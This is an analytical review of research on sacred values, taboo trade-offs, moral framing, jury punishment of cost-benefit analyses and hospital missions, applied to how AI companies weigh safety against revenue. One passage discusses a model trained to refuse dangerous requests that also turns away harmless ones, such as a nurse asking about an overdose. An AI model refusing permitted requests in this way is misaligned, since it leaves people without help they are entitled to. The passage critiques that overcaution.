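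If a company required a cost estimate for every delay, making one would reveal nothing about the executive in charge, but people might still judge the executive for it. In *Moral character evaluation*, Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum (2020) told 256 Cornell University students about two directors of one hospital who each had to decide whether to spend $3 million on saving a boy named Johnny. Alan was in the building and had many hours to think. Robert was out of reach until the last moment and had to follow his instinct. When the directors saved the boy, the students rated Robert at 6.07 and Alan at 5.61 on an 8-point scale, although neither man had chosen how long to take. When they let him die, the ratings were almost the same (5.14 for Robert and 5.22 for Alan).

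Critcher and his coauthors explain this by what observers imagine each man was thinking. Most of a separate group of 129 students expected the rushed director to feel mainly that letting someone die was wrong, and expected the other director to realize also that the money could save more lives. A mandatory cost estimate might therefore stop people from reading greed into the request for figures, but they would still know that the chief executive had the figures when he granted the six weeks of testing.

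### What a manager would want to hide

These experiments support the worry that weighing trade-offs openly attracts blame, but they also suggest that managers can reduce blame more by disguising what they are weighing than by hiding how long they took. In the original experiment, outrage at Robert for letting Johnny die after long thought was 5.71 if he wanted the money for other needs and 3.33 if he wanted the liver for another boy. Deciding quickly to keep the money lowered outrage by about 0.6, while having another child's life at stake lowered it by 2.4. Spälti's students also distinguished sharply between these kinds of trade-off. An executive who wants to skip the six weeks therefore has little reason to hurry the decision, but a strong reason to find a second danger that an early release would help avert, such as a reckless rival.

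An executive who grants the six weeks has less to fear. Spälti's studies suggest that his reputation would suffer a little because he considered the revenue, but he would keep most of the credit for the decision. If managers still destroy their cost estimates, they may be overestimating the public's reaction, or they may be worried about lawsuits, since mock jurors have also punished companies for analyzing the cost of safety.

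The hospital stories differ from decisions at an AI company in ways that could make the reaction either stronger or weaker. Participants read exactly what Robert was thinking, while outsiders usually know only what a company tells them. Johnny has a name and will certainly die without the operation, whereas an early release might add a small chance of harm to people nobody can identify. Participants also gave up nothing by saying they would dismiss Robert. An engineer who resigned in disgust would lose a salary, so her answers to a questionnaire may not reliably predict what she would do. On the other hand, colleagues who must work with an executive every day may judge him more severely than a stranger who has only read a paragraph about him.

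### Changing the description of the choice

People often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it, and Tetlock concluded from this that moral boundaries can be harshly rigid at one moment and forgiving at another. This is weaker evidence than it seems that sacred values offer little protection against a skilled speaker, because a new description sometimes contains new information. Someone who refuses to let Johnny die for the sake of higher salaries may reasonably change her mind on learning that the money would buy equipment that would save ten other children. Her value has offered her no protection if she changes her mind merely because the speaker calls the salaries "an investment in future patients".

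People do not always accept a trade-off even when it is described in terms of lives. In the version by Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum, the story stated that the hospital could use the $3 million for improvements that would save many future lives. The 95 participants in an online study still gave a director who saved Johnny 6.47 out of 8 and one who refused 3.97, perhaps because Johnny was a particular boy and the future lives saved were only a prediction.

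The political scientist Thomas Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, found a similar process outside the laboratory. He studied a proposal by General George Marshall, the head of the US Army during the Second World War, to use chemical weapons, which most governments regarded as unthinkable. Dolan argues that a taboo on a weapon can lose its hold over an individual when it conflicts with another norm he also feels bound by. Such a person can still believe in the taboo but see his choice as tragic, because every option violates some duty. An AI executive who feels responsible for keeping a dangerous technology out of worse hands is in a similar position, and the conflict may be sincere.

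Sacred values can also affect which information people are willing to use. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, 330 participants played insurance agents setting the price of insuring a house in an area with a high risk of fire. Based on the risk figures, the price would be $1,000 there, or $430 if the company charged everyone in the city the same. Some participants then learned that most residents of the high-risk area were Black. Among them, those with liberal views on race lowered their price by $190 on average, and the rest lowered theirs by $22. In a related experiment with 199 students, liberals were more likely than others to say that the company should not use the risk figures even if they were right, but no more likely to say that the figures were wrong.

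That was not necessarily a mistake, because there are good arguments against charging people more for insurance on grounds so closely tied to race. It suggests that people can refuse to use a figure without deceiving themselves about it. If the same holds for safety, an employee could refuse to let lost revenue affect a release date and still estimate that loss accurately. It would be more dangerous if nobody at the company dared to make the estimate. The insurance experiments did not test this, because the researchers supplied all the figures.

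### How firmly people hold a protected value

Many people say that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether they mean it. They asked people who had ruled out a trade-off to think of cases when it might be acceptable, and some then stopped treating the value as absolute. People also became more willing to compromise when the harm was small or unlikely, and they resolved conflicts between two protected values much as they resolved conflicts between other values. Baron and Leshner called protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* suggests that some protected values are moral rules that people overstate because they have not imagined the exceptions.

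For an AI company, the finding about unlikely harms is the most troubling. People in the experiments relaxed their absolute values when harm was unlikely, and an executive who proposes a release asks colleagues to accept only a small additional chance of a catastrophe. Those colleagues might relax their values at every release, even though small chances add up. The finding about counterexamples is more ambiguous. An employee who can imagine an exception to "never release early" may be easier to talk into a bad decision, but she is also better able to recognize when a test is no longer worth running.

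There is some reason not to take either half of this research too literally. People give up nothing by declaring in a questionnaire that they would never cut down a forest, or by admitting that they might do so to save a million lives. But even a weakly held refusal can cause practical trouble. Lim and Baron point out that government agencies need some idea of what public goods are worth to divide a budget among them, and that many people refuse to name any sum when an agency asks how much money they would accept as compensation for a loss. An agency that spent its whole budget on one protected value, such as saving species, would have nothing left for the values that other people want to protect.

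Psychologists have also disagreed about whether protected values make people pay too little attention to harm caused by doing nothing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. An AI company with this bias would worry more about attacks that its new model might make possible than about attacks that the model could have helped others prevent. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) found in three experiments that the bias was stronger for protected values. They tested the idea that such values come from rules against certain acts rather than from concern about consequences. In two of the experiments, protected values were also associated with slightly less interest in how many harmful acts there were.

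Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin (2004) reached the opposite conclusion in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*. They gave people choices about the environment that let them show a preference for acting as easily as one for not acting, and found that those with protected values preferred to act. These people tended to feel that they had a duty to protect nature as well as a duty not to harm it. They also gave the same answers whether the researchers described the outcomes as gains or losses, while other participants changed their choices with the wording.

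The design of the experiments probably explains much of the disagreement. Researchers who find omission bias have usually asked how much harm a person would cause to prevent a greater harm, for instance how many square miles of forest she would sacrifice to save 1,000. Anyone who answers less than 1,000 shows some reluctance to act, and it would be strange to answer more. Findings about sensitivity to quantity also vary, and in one design people with protected values were more sensitive to it than others. It therefore seems to matter whether someone sees the value as a prohibition or as a duty. In an AI company, one employee may see safety as a prohibition on ever releasing a dangerous model, and another may see it as a duty to build defenses quickly, even if this requires a more capable model.

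Tanner and Medin's result on wording is the best evidence in this group for the hopeful reading that a sacred value protects people from manipulation. It is consistent with Tetlock's finding that a new description can win people over. Calling the same outcome "200 lakes saved" instead of "400 lakes lost" doesn't change the conflict between nature and money, whereas calling a taboo trade-off tragic adds a second sacred value. People with strong commitments may resist the first kind of redescription but still be swayed by the second.

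### Offering money

In *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether material incentives make Israelis and Palestinians more willing to compromise over something sacred, as an economist would expect. Participants read about peace deals that would require their side to give up something that many of them held sacred. Some read about the deal alone, while others read about the same deal with either an added material benefit or a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up part of one of its own sacred claims. Among people for whom the issue was sacred, the material benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, and the symbolic concession reduced it.

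*Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) reports that researchers questioned Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees, and students who did and did not support Hamas. They asked about compromises over exchanging land for peace, sovereignty over Jerusalem, refugees' right to return to their former homes, and recognition that the other side's sacred values were valid. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Scott Atran as saying that offers of large sums, or of a life free from political violence, also backfired in studies of other peoples. This happened even with values that had no religious meaning at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. Safety in an AI company could therefore provoke the same reaction without having a religious origin.

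In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod draw on this research to argue against the usual advice to negotiators, which is to leave sacred values until the end of the talks or to offer enough money to get around them. If they are right, a company that promised its safety team a bonus for finishing in three weeks instead of six might make the team more determined to take all six. It might do better to admit publicly that the team had been right about an earlier release, which would recognize what the team cares about.

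Extending these findings to AI companies is a guess. The Israelis and Palestinians were judging an offer connected with an enemy, after decades of violence, and they reported attitudes rather than taking part in a negotiation. Employees of an AI company would be judging an offer from their own employer, and many of them own shares that gain value when the company sells more. They may be so used to mixing money with their mission that a bonus no longer offends them. An employee who did take offense could be right or wrong about the risk, since an insulting offer may harden a team's position but tells it nothing new about the model.

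### The attraction of doing no harm at all

Some resistance to trade-offs seems to come from a wish to cause no harm at all. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, asked 380 people online to choose between two plans for feeding the hungry. In one version, the first plan would feed 100 families without harming the rain forest, and the second would feed 500 but destroy one acre. The second plan was chosen by 46.1%. In the other version, the plans would feed the same numbers of families but destroy one acre and two acres, and 78.4% chose the second. The second plan would feed 400 more families and destroy one more acre in both versions, but people were more willing to choose it when either plan would destroy some forest.

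The same thing happened with human lives. When people imagined being a doctor who could take one dying child off life support to save $60,000 for cancer research, 28.6% said they would do it. Another group had to choose between taking one child off life support to save $800 and taking two off to save $50,000. In that group, 69.9% chose two, although the second death would add only $49,200. Berman and Kupor think that once people cannot avoid breaking a principle, they want the violation to be worth it. In another study, about damage to the ozone layer, participants who could avoid all harm said they mainly wanted to do as little harm as possible. Those who could not avoid it cared more about whether the harm produced enough benefit.

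One of the studies involved real money. Registered Democrats and Republicans each decided on donations that the researchers would make if that participant won a raffle. They could give their own party's cause an extra $2 if they accepted an extra $1 for the opposing side. Only 35.1% accepted when the opposing side would otherwise receive nothing, compared with 67.5% when it would receive $2 in any case. The sums were small, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the other studies on the grounds that their choices about forests were hypothetical.

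These experiments point to a difficulty for companies that admit their products carry some risk. The wish to do no harm at all will help a manager keep a rule such as "never skip the weapons tests", but every release breaks the rule "never put the public at risk". If the company admits this, its staff may behave like the people who had to destroy the first acre, and become more willing to accept further risk as long as the benefits are large. If it pretends that its models are perfectly safe, its staff may keep wanting to do no harm at all, but they will be reasoning from a falsehood. Berman and Kupor did not select people who held the forest or human life sacred in the strict sense, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in people who do.

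### Putting a number on the aversion

Economists who study choices have tried to measure how much people dislike a taboo trade-off, separately from how much they value the things being traded. In *Taboo trade-off aversion*, Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) started with a standard model of choice, which gives each effect of a policy a weight and adds up the results. They then subtracted a penalty if a policy saves people money or time but causes more deaths or injuries. They found a sizable aversion to such trade-offs in people's choices among transport policies.

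In *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020) asked Dutch adults to choose between ways of ending a lockdown that differed in their effects on deaths, incomes, education and taxes. Most people were willing to make trade-offs. To prevent one death, the average respondent would accept a large and lasting loss of income for 77 households, or a lasting setback at school for 18 children. But a substantial share had an additional dislike of policies that combined more deaths with lower taxes.

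A fixed penalty works differently from a heavy weight. Take again the invented company that values a fall of one in a thousand in the chance of a catastrophe at $5 billion, and suppose it also attaches a penalty of t to any decision that gains money by giving up safety:

V = M + w × S − t.

Suppose the penalty t is $1 billion. Skipping a test would earn the company $0.8 billion and raise the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000, which the company counts as a loss of $0.5 billion. Without the penalty, it would skip the test and gain $0.3 billion. With the penalty, skipping would leave it $0.7 billion worse off, so it runs the test. If the money and the risk were both ten times as large, the company would earn $8 billion, count the risk as a $5 billion loss and incur the same $1 billion penalty. It would then skip the test and gain $2 billion, although the ratio of money to risk is the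 same and the danger is ten times as great.

A company with values of this kind would turn down many small temptations and give in to a few large ones. Its record of refusals would look impressive but reveal little about what it would do when the stakes were highest. The penalty also fits the rain-forest result. If every option trades some harm for a benefit, each one carries the penalty, so it cancels out and people compare only the harms and benefits.

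A fixed penalty fits less well with Baron and Leshner's finding that people object less to small and unlikely harms, since it should matter most for those harms. People may not count a very small risk as giving up safety. The company would then be strictest about moderate risks. It would accept tiny risks, which add up, and large risks that came with enough money. Researchers cannot tell from the choice models how many people would refuse any amount of money, because someone with an infinite penalty makes the same choices as someone whose price was higher than anything offered.

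## Experiments on moral language and moral reputation in organizations

In the experiments on taboo trade-offs, strangers judged a decision that somebody had already made. Inside a company, someone first has to argue for a safety measure, and may later have to revise it or explain what it cost. A safety lead who wants six more weeks of testing can tell the board that releasing early would be wrong, or that a bad release would cost more than a delay. Moral language seems to help her win the argument, but it may also make it harder for the company to change its mind later or to show anyone its cost calculations. None of the research described here involved AI developers, and most participants read short invented stories, often online.

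### Winning the argument

Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) found in *The money or the morals?* that when employees want their company to act on a social problem, moral language influences managers more than financial arguments, although employees tend to believe they should talk about money. TheVGA effect was stronger when the moral language fit the company's own values and mission. They asked employees which arguments they had used and managers how effective the appeals had been. In slides on the work before its publication, Mayer (2016) reported that across five studies the business case had no effect, while the moral case sometimes helped. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, explains that managers commit resources because they expect to feel guilty if they ignore a moral appeal.

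Most of this evidence comes from surveys, with one experiment. Employees may use moral language only for causes their managers already favor, and a survey would then overstate the language's effect.

A moral case for testing should fit unusually well at an AI company whose stated mission is safety, but so would almost any request that mentions safety. Rice Business advises employees to listen closely to what their company says about its values and echo it. That advice would work equally well for a team that wanted a larger model and called it safety research. A board that felt guilty might also give the safety lead her six weeks of testing without asking whether three would be enough.

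Moral reasons can also win support for the person who gives them. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support*, people read about a chief executive who introduced free lunches. They supported the program more, and thought better of the executive, if he gave a moral reason for it instead of a practical one. However, approving of free lunches required no sacrifice from them. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a review that pools earlier research, reports mixed evidence that moral appeals change what people do.

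Mayer's slides cite 1989 research by Bird and Waters, who found that managers seldom mention morality when they try to influence employees. This habit, known as moral muteness, is odd if moral language works. Kreps and Monin (2011) wrote about ambivalence over moral framing in an article named after the slogan "doing well by doing good", which combines a moral argument with a business one. A manager may put a moral worry in business terms because she expects her listeners to care about profit, or because she doesn't want to imply that colleagues who disagree with her are bad people. A business argument is also easier to take back if the facts change.

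### Taking back a moral position

Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, tested how people judge leaders who change their minds. In one study, nearly 800 people recruited online read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some read a practical reason for the position, such as avoiding the cost of changing government systems, while others read that it was "a matter of justice". Participants rated the politician, learned that the politician had switched sides, and gave a second rating.

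*Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) reports that participants thought politicians who abandoned a position they had first justified on moral grounds were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who abandoned a practical position. Participants did not think them any braver. Even people who agreed with the new position thought the change was hypocritical, though slightly less so.

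The researchers ran 15 studies with almost 6,000 participants in all. Some of the stories were about business, including one about a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system. The effect was modest and several of the studies did not find it, but it held up when the researchers combined the data. Participants judged leaders most harshly for giving up a moral position for practical reasons. They were slightly more favorable if an experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, had changed the leader's mind. They still saw the leader as hypocritical, but also as courageous.

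Suppose a chief executive calls six weeks of testing a moral duty, and a year later his engineers find a test that catches the same faults in three weeks. If he announces the shorter period, he risks looking like a hypocrite, even though nobody would be less safe, so he might keep a rule that no longer helps. An executive who had called six weeks "what our current tests need" could make the same change with less risk to his reputation.

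The penalty for changing a moral position can also hold a company to a rule that still helps, much as the briefcase owner in Frank's example is protected from theft by his temper. But observers may punish a company that changed its policy because it learned something as severely as one that gave in to pressure. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, some critics saw a broken promise. Whether such criticism is fair depends on why a company changed its policy.

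People may be better at distinguishing a real change of mind from pandering than these studies suggest. Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that the stories left out details people normally use to do this. Participants had only a few sentences to read. A company could supply more, for instance by stating in advance what evidence would lead it to shorten the tests and then publishing that evidence. Its own engineers would also know whether the new test worked.

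Employees would know if the company didn't act on its moral language. Rees, Smith and Soderberg, in *Psychological Reactance to Leader Moral Hypocrisy*, surveyed pairs of employees and managers and found more resentment among employees whose managers preached ethics without practicing it. The resentful employees were also more likely to break rules, and laboratory experiments gave similar results. If an executive praises safety every week but approves every exception, engineers may therefore skip more tests than they would have if the executive had said nothing.

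### Showing jurors the calculation

Spälti's participants thought only slightly less of someone who hesitated before choosing a life over money. *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), by the economist Kip Viscusi, examined how jurors might respond when a company calculates the trade-off, chooses the money, and somebody dies. Viscusi asked 489 people eligible for jury service about a carmaker that had not changed a car's electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life saved. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others.

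The versions differed in whether the company had weighed the cost against the lives and, if so, what value it had placed on a life. A later study with 206 people added two more versions. The table gives the results, as compiled in Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
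| Valued a life at $800,000, as in the court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued a life at $3 million, as the government's car safety agency did | No lower | $10 million |
| Did not use an analysis that a staff engineer had made | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that such analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

With a life valued at $3 million, the change would have cost $40 million and brought $30 million in benefits. The company was therefore right to reject it by the government's own standard, yet the median award was ten times as high as when the company had calculated nothing. Jurors punished the company more heavily when it placed a higher value on life. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates toward it. Jurors wanted to charge the company more than it had been willing to pay, so a higher figure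 gave them a higher starting point. The awards fit this explanation fairly well, since they were about 4.4 times the lower value and 3.3 times the higher one.

Jurors may have been punishing companies for knowing the danger as well as for calculating its cost in dollars. The companies that made an analysis knew how many deaths to expect, while the company that made none thought the design might carry some risk but did not believe the risk was significant. Many people think it is worse to go ahead knowing that ten people will probably die than to underestimate the danger, and they could think so without objecting to putting a price on life. A fairer test would have compared two companies that both expected ten deaths, only one of which had converted them into dollars.

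The results resemble what has happened in real trials. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought they should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Ford Pinto, because Ford had decided against spending $11 per car to make it safer. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs' lawyers had a 1973 memo in which an engineer, Edward Ivey, valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror said of the company, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

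Viscusi objects that the memo put far too low a value on a life. Economists' estimates at the time of the trial were about $7 million, 35 times as high. Using that figure raises the benefit of moving the tank from $2.20 to $77 per car, well above the $8.59 cost, so a proper calculation would have favored the safer car. Ivey had added that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life", but he kept his low figure. A company that considered life beyond price and therefore calculated nothing might have moved the tank, or might never have discovered how much good moving it would do.

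Viscusi found no sign of a similar analysis in General Motors' later handling of faulty ignition switches, and warned that companies might respond to such verdicts by no longer doing these analyses. A company that did one and kept it secret would look the same from outside. Either way, outsiders might see no estimates because the company feared a jury, even if it didn't treat safety as sacred. An AI company's lawyers might advise against writing down how much revenue would justify a small risk of catastrophe, even if nobody there objected to the comparison. The absence of such a document is therefore poor evidence about what the staff believe.

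People also react more strongly to new dangers than to missed improvements. In surveys that Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay $1.04 extra for a bottle of insecticide that cut the risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. Almost everyone refused to buy a bottle that raised the risk by the same amount, even at a discount. When the increase was only 1 in 10,000, 77% still refused, and the others wanted $2.86 off. An AI company might therefore expect a milder reaction to delaying a safety improvement than to releasing a model with a new danger, even if both decisions add the same risk.

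The last row of the table suggests that a company can reduce the penalty by showing that its analyses have made its products safer. Viscusi would go further and protect companies in court if they follow the government's method and its value for a life, unless they reject a safety measure that the analysis favored. Better jury instructions may not be enough, since Viscusi (2002) found mock jurors unwilling or unable to follow the instructions they were given. The protection would be hard to extend to AI companies. The government has an agreed value for preventing a road death, and engineers can estimate from crash records how many deaths a part will prevent, but no comparable record exists for an AI catastrophe.

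Viscusi's participants also answered alone and with no money at stake, whereas real juries discuss a case before deciding. In another of his studies, *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than ordinary citizens and were less inclined to insist on zero risk. A regulator with technical staff might likewise react more calmly to an AI company's risk estimates than the public would.

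### Overlooking the costs of a moral cause

People may judge the harm done by a safety measure more leniently if they see the measure as a moral cause. Graso, Chen and Reynolds (2020) tested this during the pandemic in *Moralization of Covid-19 health response*. Americans read about harms such as deaths, public shaming and abuse of power by the police, and found them more acceptable when they resulted from efforts to protect people's health from Covid-19 than when they resulted from efforts to protect the economy or reduce traffic deaths. In a second study, New Zealanders rated the quality of a research proposal lower when it questioned continuing the country's strategy of eliminating the virus than when it questioned abandoning that strategy, although both versions contained the same amount of information about methods.

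Outrage accounted for much of the difference. Graso and colleagues found that participants felt less outrage when health measures caused a cost, and that the gap was wider among liberals and among people who worried about catching the virus.

The first result is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who believes that a lockdown prevents more deaths than it causes can reasonably accept deaths from it that she would not accept for economic growth. The ratings of the research proposals are harder to defend, because questioning a popular policy does not make a study's methods worse. Graso said in a statement from the University of Otago (2020) that moralizing the pandemic response could lead people to discount peer-reviewed evidence of its human toll.

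AI companies face a smaller version of this problem when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model will also refuse some harmless ones, perhaps from a nurse asking about an overdose. Staff who see refusals as part of a moral duty may accept turning her away without counting how many such people there are, and may look for faults in the methods of a colleague who does count them. The company would then keep a filter that did more harm than good. These experiments support the view that treating a value as sacred distorts decisions, because they show people applying different standards to evidence.

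The distortion also affects people who favor less caution. The Illinois News Bureau reports that very conservative participants were less outraged than liberals by arguments against Covid restrictions, but more outraged when a scientist challenged a state's decision to keep businesses open. An engineer who feels a moral duty to cure diseases with AI might similarly overlook the dangers of an early release. In a company with both kinds of employee, each may notice harms that the other misses, if they can still discuss them.

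### Whether a good record becomes an excuse

Critics sometimes accuse AI companies of using safety to excuse self-interest. Psychologists have studied a related effect in individuals called moral licensing, in which people who have shown themselves to be good feel freer to act questionably. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could work. Good deeds may earn credit that offsets later bad ones, which everyone still recognizes as bad. Or they may serve as credentials that make a doubtful act look innocent. In one older study, restaurants were more likely to turn away a Black couple for breaking the dress code if they had already turned away a white couple for the same reason.

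The best-known experiments are by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001). In the first, participants responded to statements about women that were either blatantly sexist or milder, then said whether a job in the cement business suited men better. Men who had the chance to reject blatant sexism were more willing to prefer a man for the job than men who saw the milder statements. The difference was large for men, at 0.87 standard deviations, but almost absent for women. In the second experiment, participants chose the best of five job applicants. Those whose outstanding applicant was a woman or a Black man later expressed stronger preferences for a man or a white person, respectively, in another job.

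Neither result has held up well. A later replication of the first experiment at many universities found a difference of only 0.14. Xiao and colleagues repeated the second with 932 Americans online. Choosing a Black applicant made practically no difference to participants' later preferences about race, while choosing a woman made them less inclined to prefer a man, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The gender result is the opposite of licensing and looks more like consistency, in which people who have acted well once try to keep doing so.

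Publication bias probably explains much of the earlier enthusiasm, since journals have been more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. The latest meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), combined the results of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations in published results and 0.02 in unpublished ones. The table shows the average effect before and after a correction for this bias. Positive numbers mean that people behaved worse after doing good.

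| Experiments | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | Slightly below 0 |
| Nobody observed the participant | 0.13 | About 0 |
| Others were present but not watching directly | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Someone observed the participant | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Moral licensing seems to depend on an audience. Rotella and colleagues suggest that a good reputation takes more effort to build than to keep, so people who have one can slacken a little. This could also explain why online replications fail, since participants at home have nobody to impress. But the result for observed participants rests on only 11 measurements from 546 people, and the corrected effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. The experiments also differed in many ways besides whether someone was watching.

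AI companies have a large audience, so the result might apply to them more than the overall average suggests. But Rotella and colleagues left out experiments in which people felt licensed by someone else's good deeds, so their figures are little evidence about an engineer who cuts a corner because her employer is known for safety, or about a new chief executive who inherits that reputation. The experiments also measured small lapses, such as giving less to charity, shortly after a good act. A decision to release a dangerous model would be a much larger lapse.

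If reputation does work this way, it may encourage companies to hide changes to their safety practices. Observers tend to be lenient about a minor or ambiguous lapse by a person with a good record, but Kreps and colleagues found that they judge a leader harshly for openly reversing a moral position. A company known for safety might therefore damage its reputation less by quietly running fewer tests than by announcing a shorter testing period and explaining why. Nobody appears to have tested this in a company. An outside auditor who counted the tests would make the quiet change harder to hide, and could also confirm that an announced change was made for good reasons.

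## Evidence from medicine: missions, money and the price of a life

Few participants in those experiments had money at stake, but hospitals always do. Some hospitals have a moral mission and compete with for-profit ones, so researchers can check whether a mission changes behavior under financial pressure. Two other cases from medicine are a charity that refused free vaccines on principle and an English public body that states openly how much it will pay for a year of healthy life.

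### Hospitals with and without a mission

In the United States, for-profit hospitals can pay their surplus to investors, while private nonprofit hospitals cannot and are largely exempt from tax because they are supposed to serve the community. Public hospitals belong to a city, county or state. If a mission protects an organization from commercial pressure, nonprofit hospitals should respond less than for-profit ones when offered money to change what they do.

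In the early 1990s, California began paying extra public money to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, found that both for-profit and nonprofit private hospitals attracted more of the poor patients who now brought in money, many of them from public hospitals, but left most uninsured patients to the public hospitals. Duggan concluded that nonprofit managers responded to money just as strongly as for-profit managers and were "no more altruistic". Public hospitals did not respond this way because they had little to gain, since local governments cut their own funding as the new money arrived. The extra spending did not seem to improve the health of the poor.

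This supports the view that a mission changes nothing, although the program did not require nonprofit hospitals to act against theirs. It paid them to treat the poor, which many of them existed to do, so a manager could take the money with a clear conscience. Paying hospitals to turn poor patients away would have been closer to a taboo trade-off. The way the nonprofits chose among poor patients is harder to excuse, since the uninsured needed care at least as much as the insured. The public hospitals were restrained by a budget rule, not by better values. An AI company could borrow that idea by making sure that the executives who choose a release date earn nothing extra from an early one.

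Nonprofit hospitals look better in studies of which services they offer. Horwitz, in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, studied more than 30 services at urban general hospitals between 1988 and 2000 and found that each type of owner specialized according to how profitable the services were. She thought the hospitals' different goals explained this better than their different access to capital. In a later study of 2,500 urban hospitals, summarized by Healthcare Dive, nonprofits were 6.2 percentage points more likely than similar for-profits to offer a service that made little or no money, and public hospitals were 9 points more likely than for-profits to do so. Psychiatric care and addiction treatment are typical of such services.

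A mission may therefore have more influence on which services a hospital sets up, a decision it makes rarely and in public, than on which patients it tries to attract each week. But the effect is modest, at about six extra nonprofits in every hundred for a typical service, and it may not come from conviction, since a nonprofit that closed all its unprofitable departments might have trouble justifying its tax exemption. It is also unclear whether patients are better off. Medical Economics reports that the later study could not determine whether any type of hospital offered a better mix of services. *Hospital ownership and cost and quality of care*, a 2001 study of Medicare patients with four common conditions, found no difference by ownership in survival, physical and mental functioning, or living arrangements, although patients at for-profit hospitals cost Medicare more.

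All these comparisons have a selection problem, because hospitals of different types also differ in other ways. Suppose that 70% of large hospitals and 30% of small ones offer emergency psychiatric care, whoever owns them. If 80% of nonprofits are large but only 50% of for-profits are, then 62% of nonprofits and 50% of for-profits will offer it. A researcher who ignored size would wrongly attribute the 12-point gap to the nonprofits' mission. Researchers can adjust for size, but not for everything that led an investor to open a hospital in one suburb rather than another.

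Staff also choose their employers. If doctors who care about poor patients prefer to work at nonprofits, the mission may work by attracting them rather than by changing anyone's mind. The same could be true of an AI company known for safety. In that case, its mission would have much less effect if the company began hiring people who cared less about safety.

Takeovers let researchers compare the same hospital under different owners. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition*, compared 51 American hospitals that private equity firms bought with 259 similar ones that the firms did not buy. After the takeovers, infections, falls and other harms that Medicare patients suffered in the hospital rose by 25.4% relative to the comparison group, or 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from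 central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins, rose by 37.7% even though the hospitals inserted 16.2% fewer lines.

Deaths in the hospital fell slightly, however, possibly because the hospitals' patients had become somewhat younger and less poor and the hospitals transferred more of them elsewhere. Deaths within 30 days of discharge did not change relative to the comparison group. Selection is also a problem here, since investors choose which hospitals to buy and may pick ones that were about to change anyway. Besides weakening a mission, a takeover usually adds debt, because private equity firms borrow much of the purchase price. A hospital that has to repay that debt might cut nursing staff whatever its values. The study is good evidence that financial pressure can harm patients. It is weaker evidence that a stronger mission would have protected them, because some of the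 hospitals may have been run for profit already.

### Refusing a million free vaccines

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) has a policy against accepting medical products as gifts from companies. This made it difficult to obtain the vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia in children, because only Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline made it. From 2009, MSF tried to persuade both companies to sell it the vaccine at the lowest price they offered anyone. In 2013 MSF paid about $7 a dose in a refugee camp in South Sudan, and because of the cost it vaccinated children only up to the age of two instead of five. *Ensuring access to affordable, timely vaccines in emergencies* (Elder, Saitta and colleagues, 2019) describes these events mainly from MSF's perspective.

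In December 2014, after five years of failed negotiations, MSF made an exception to its donation policy and accepted free doses of pneumonia vaccine from Pfizer and GSK, which promised to work on a lasting solution. Ravelo (2015), in *MSF bends donation policy for pneumonia vaccine*, noted that the gift might weaken MSF's campaign for lower prices. No solution followed, and in May 2016 MSF had to buy Pfizer's vaccine from local pharmacies in Greece for about $68 a dose, roughly 20 times the lowest price in the world. That September, GSK agreed to sell its vaccine to humanitarian organizations for $3.05 a dose. Pfizer did not match the price but offered to donate more doses, a million according to Mukherjee (2016) in *Why Doctors Without Borders Is Rejecting 1 Million Free Vaccines From Pfizer*. MSF turned the offer down in October.

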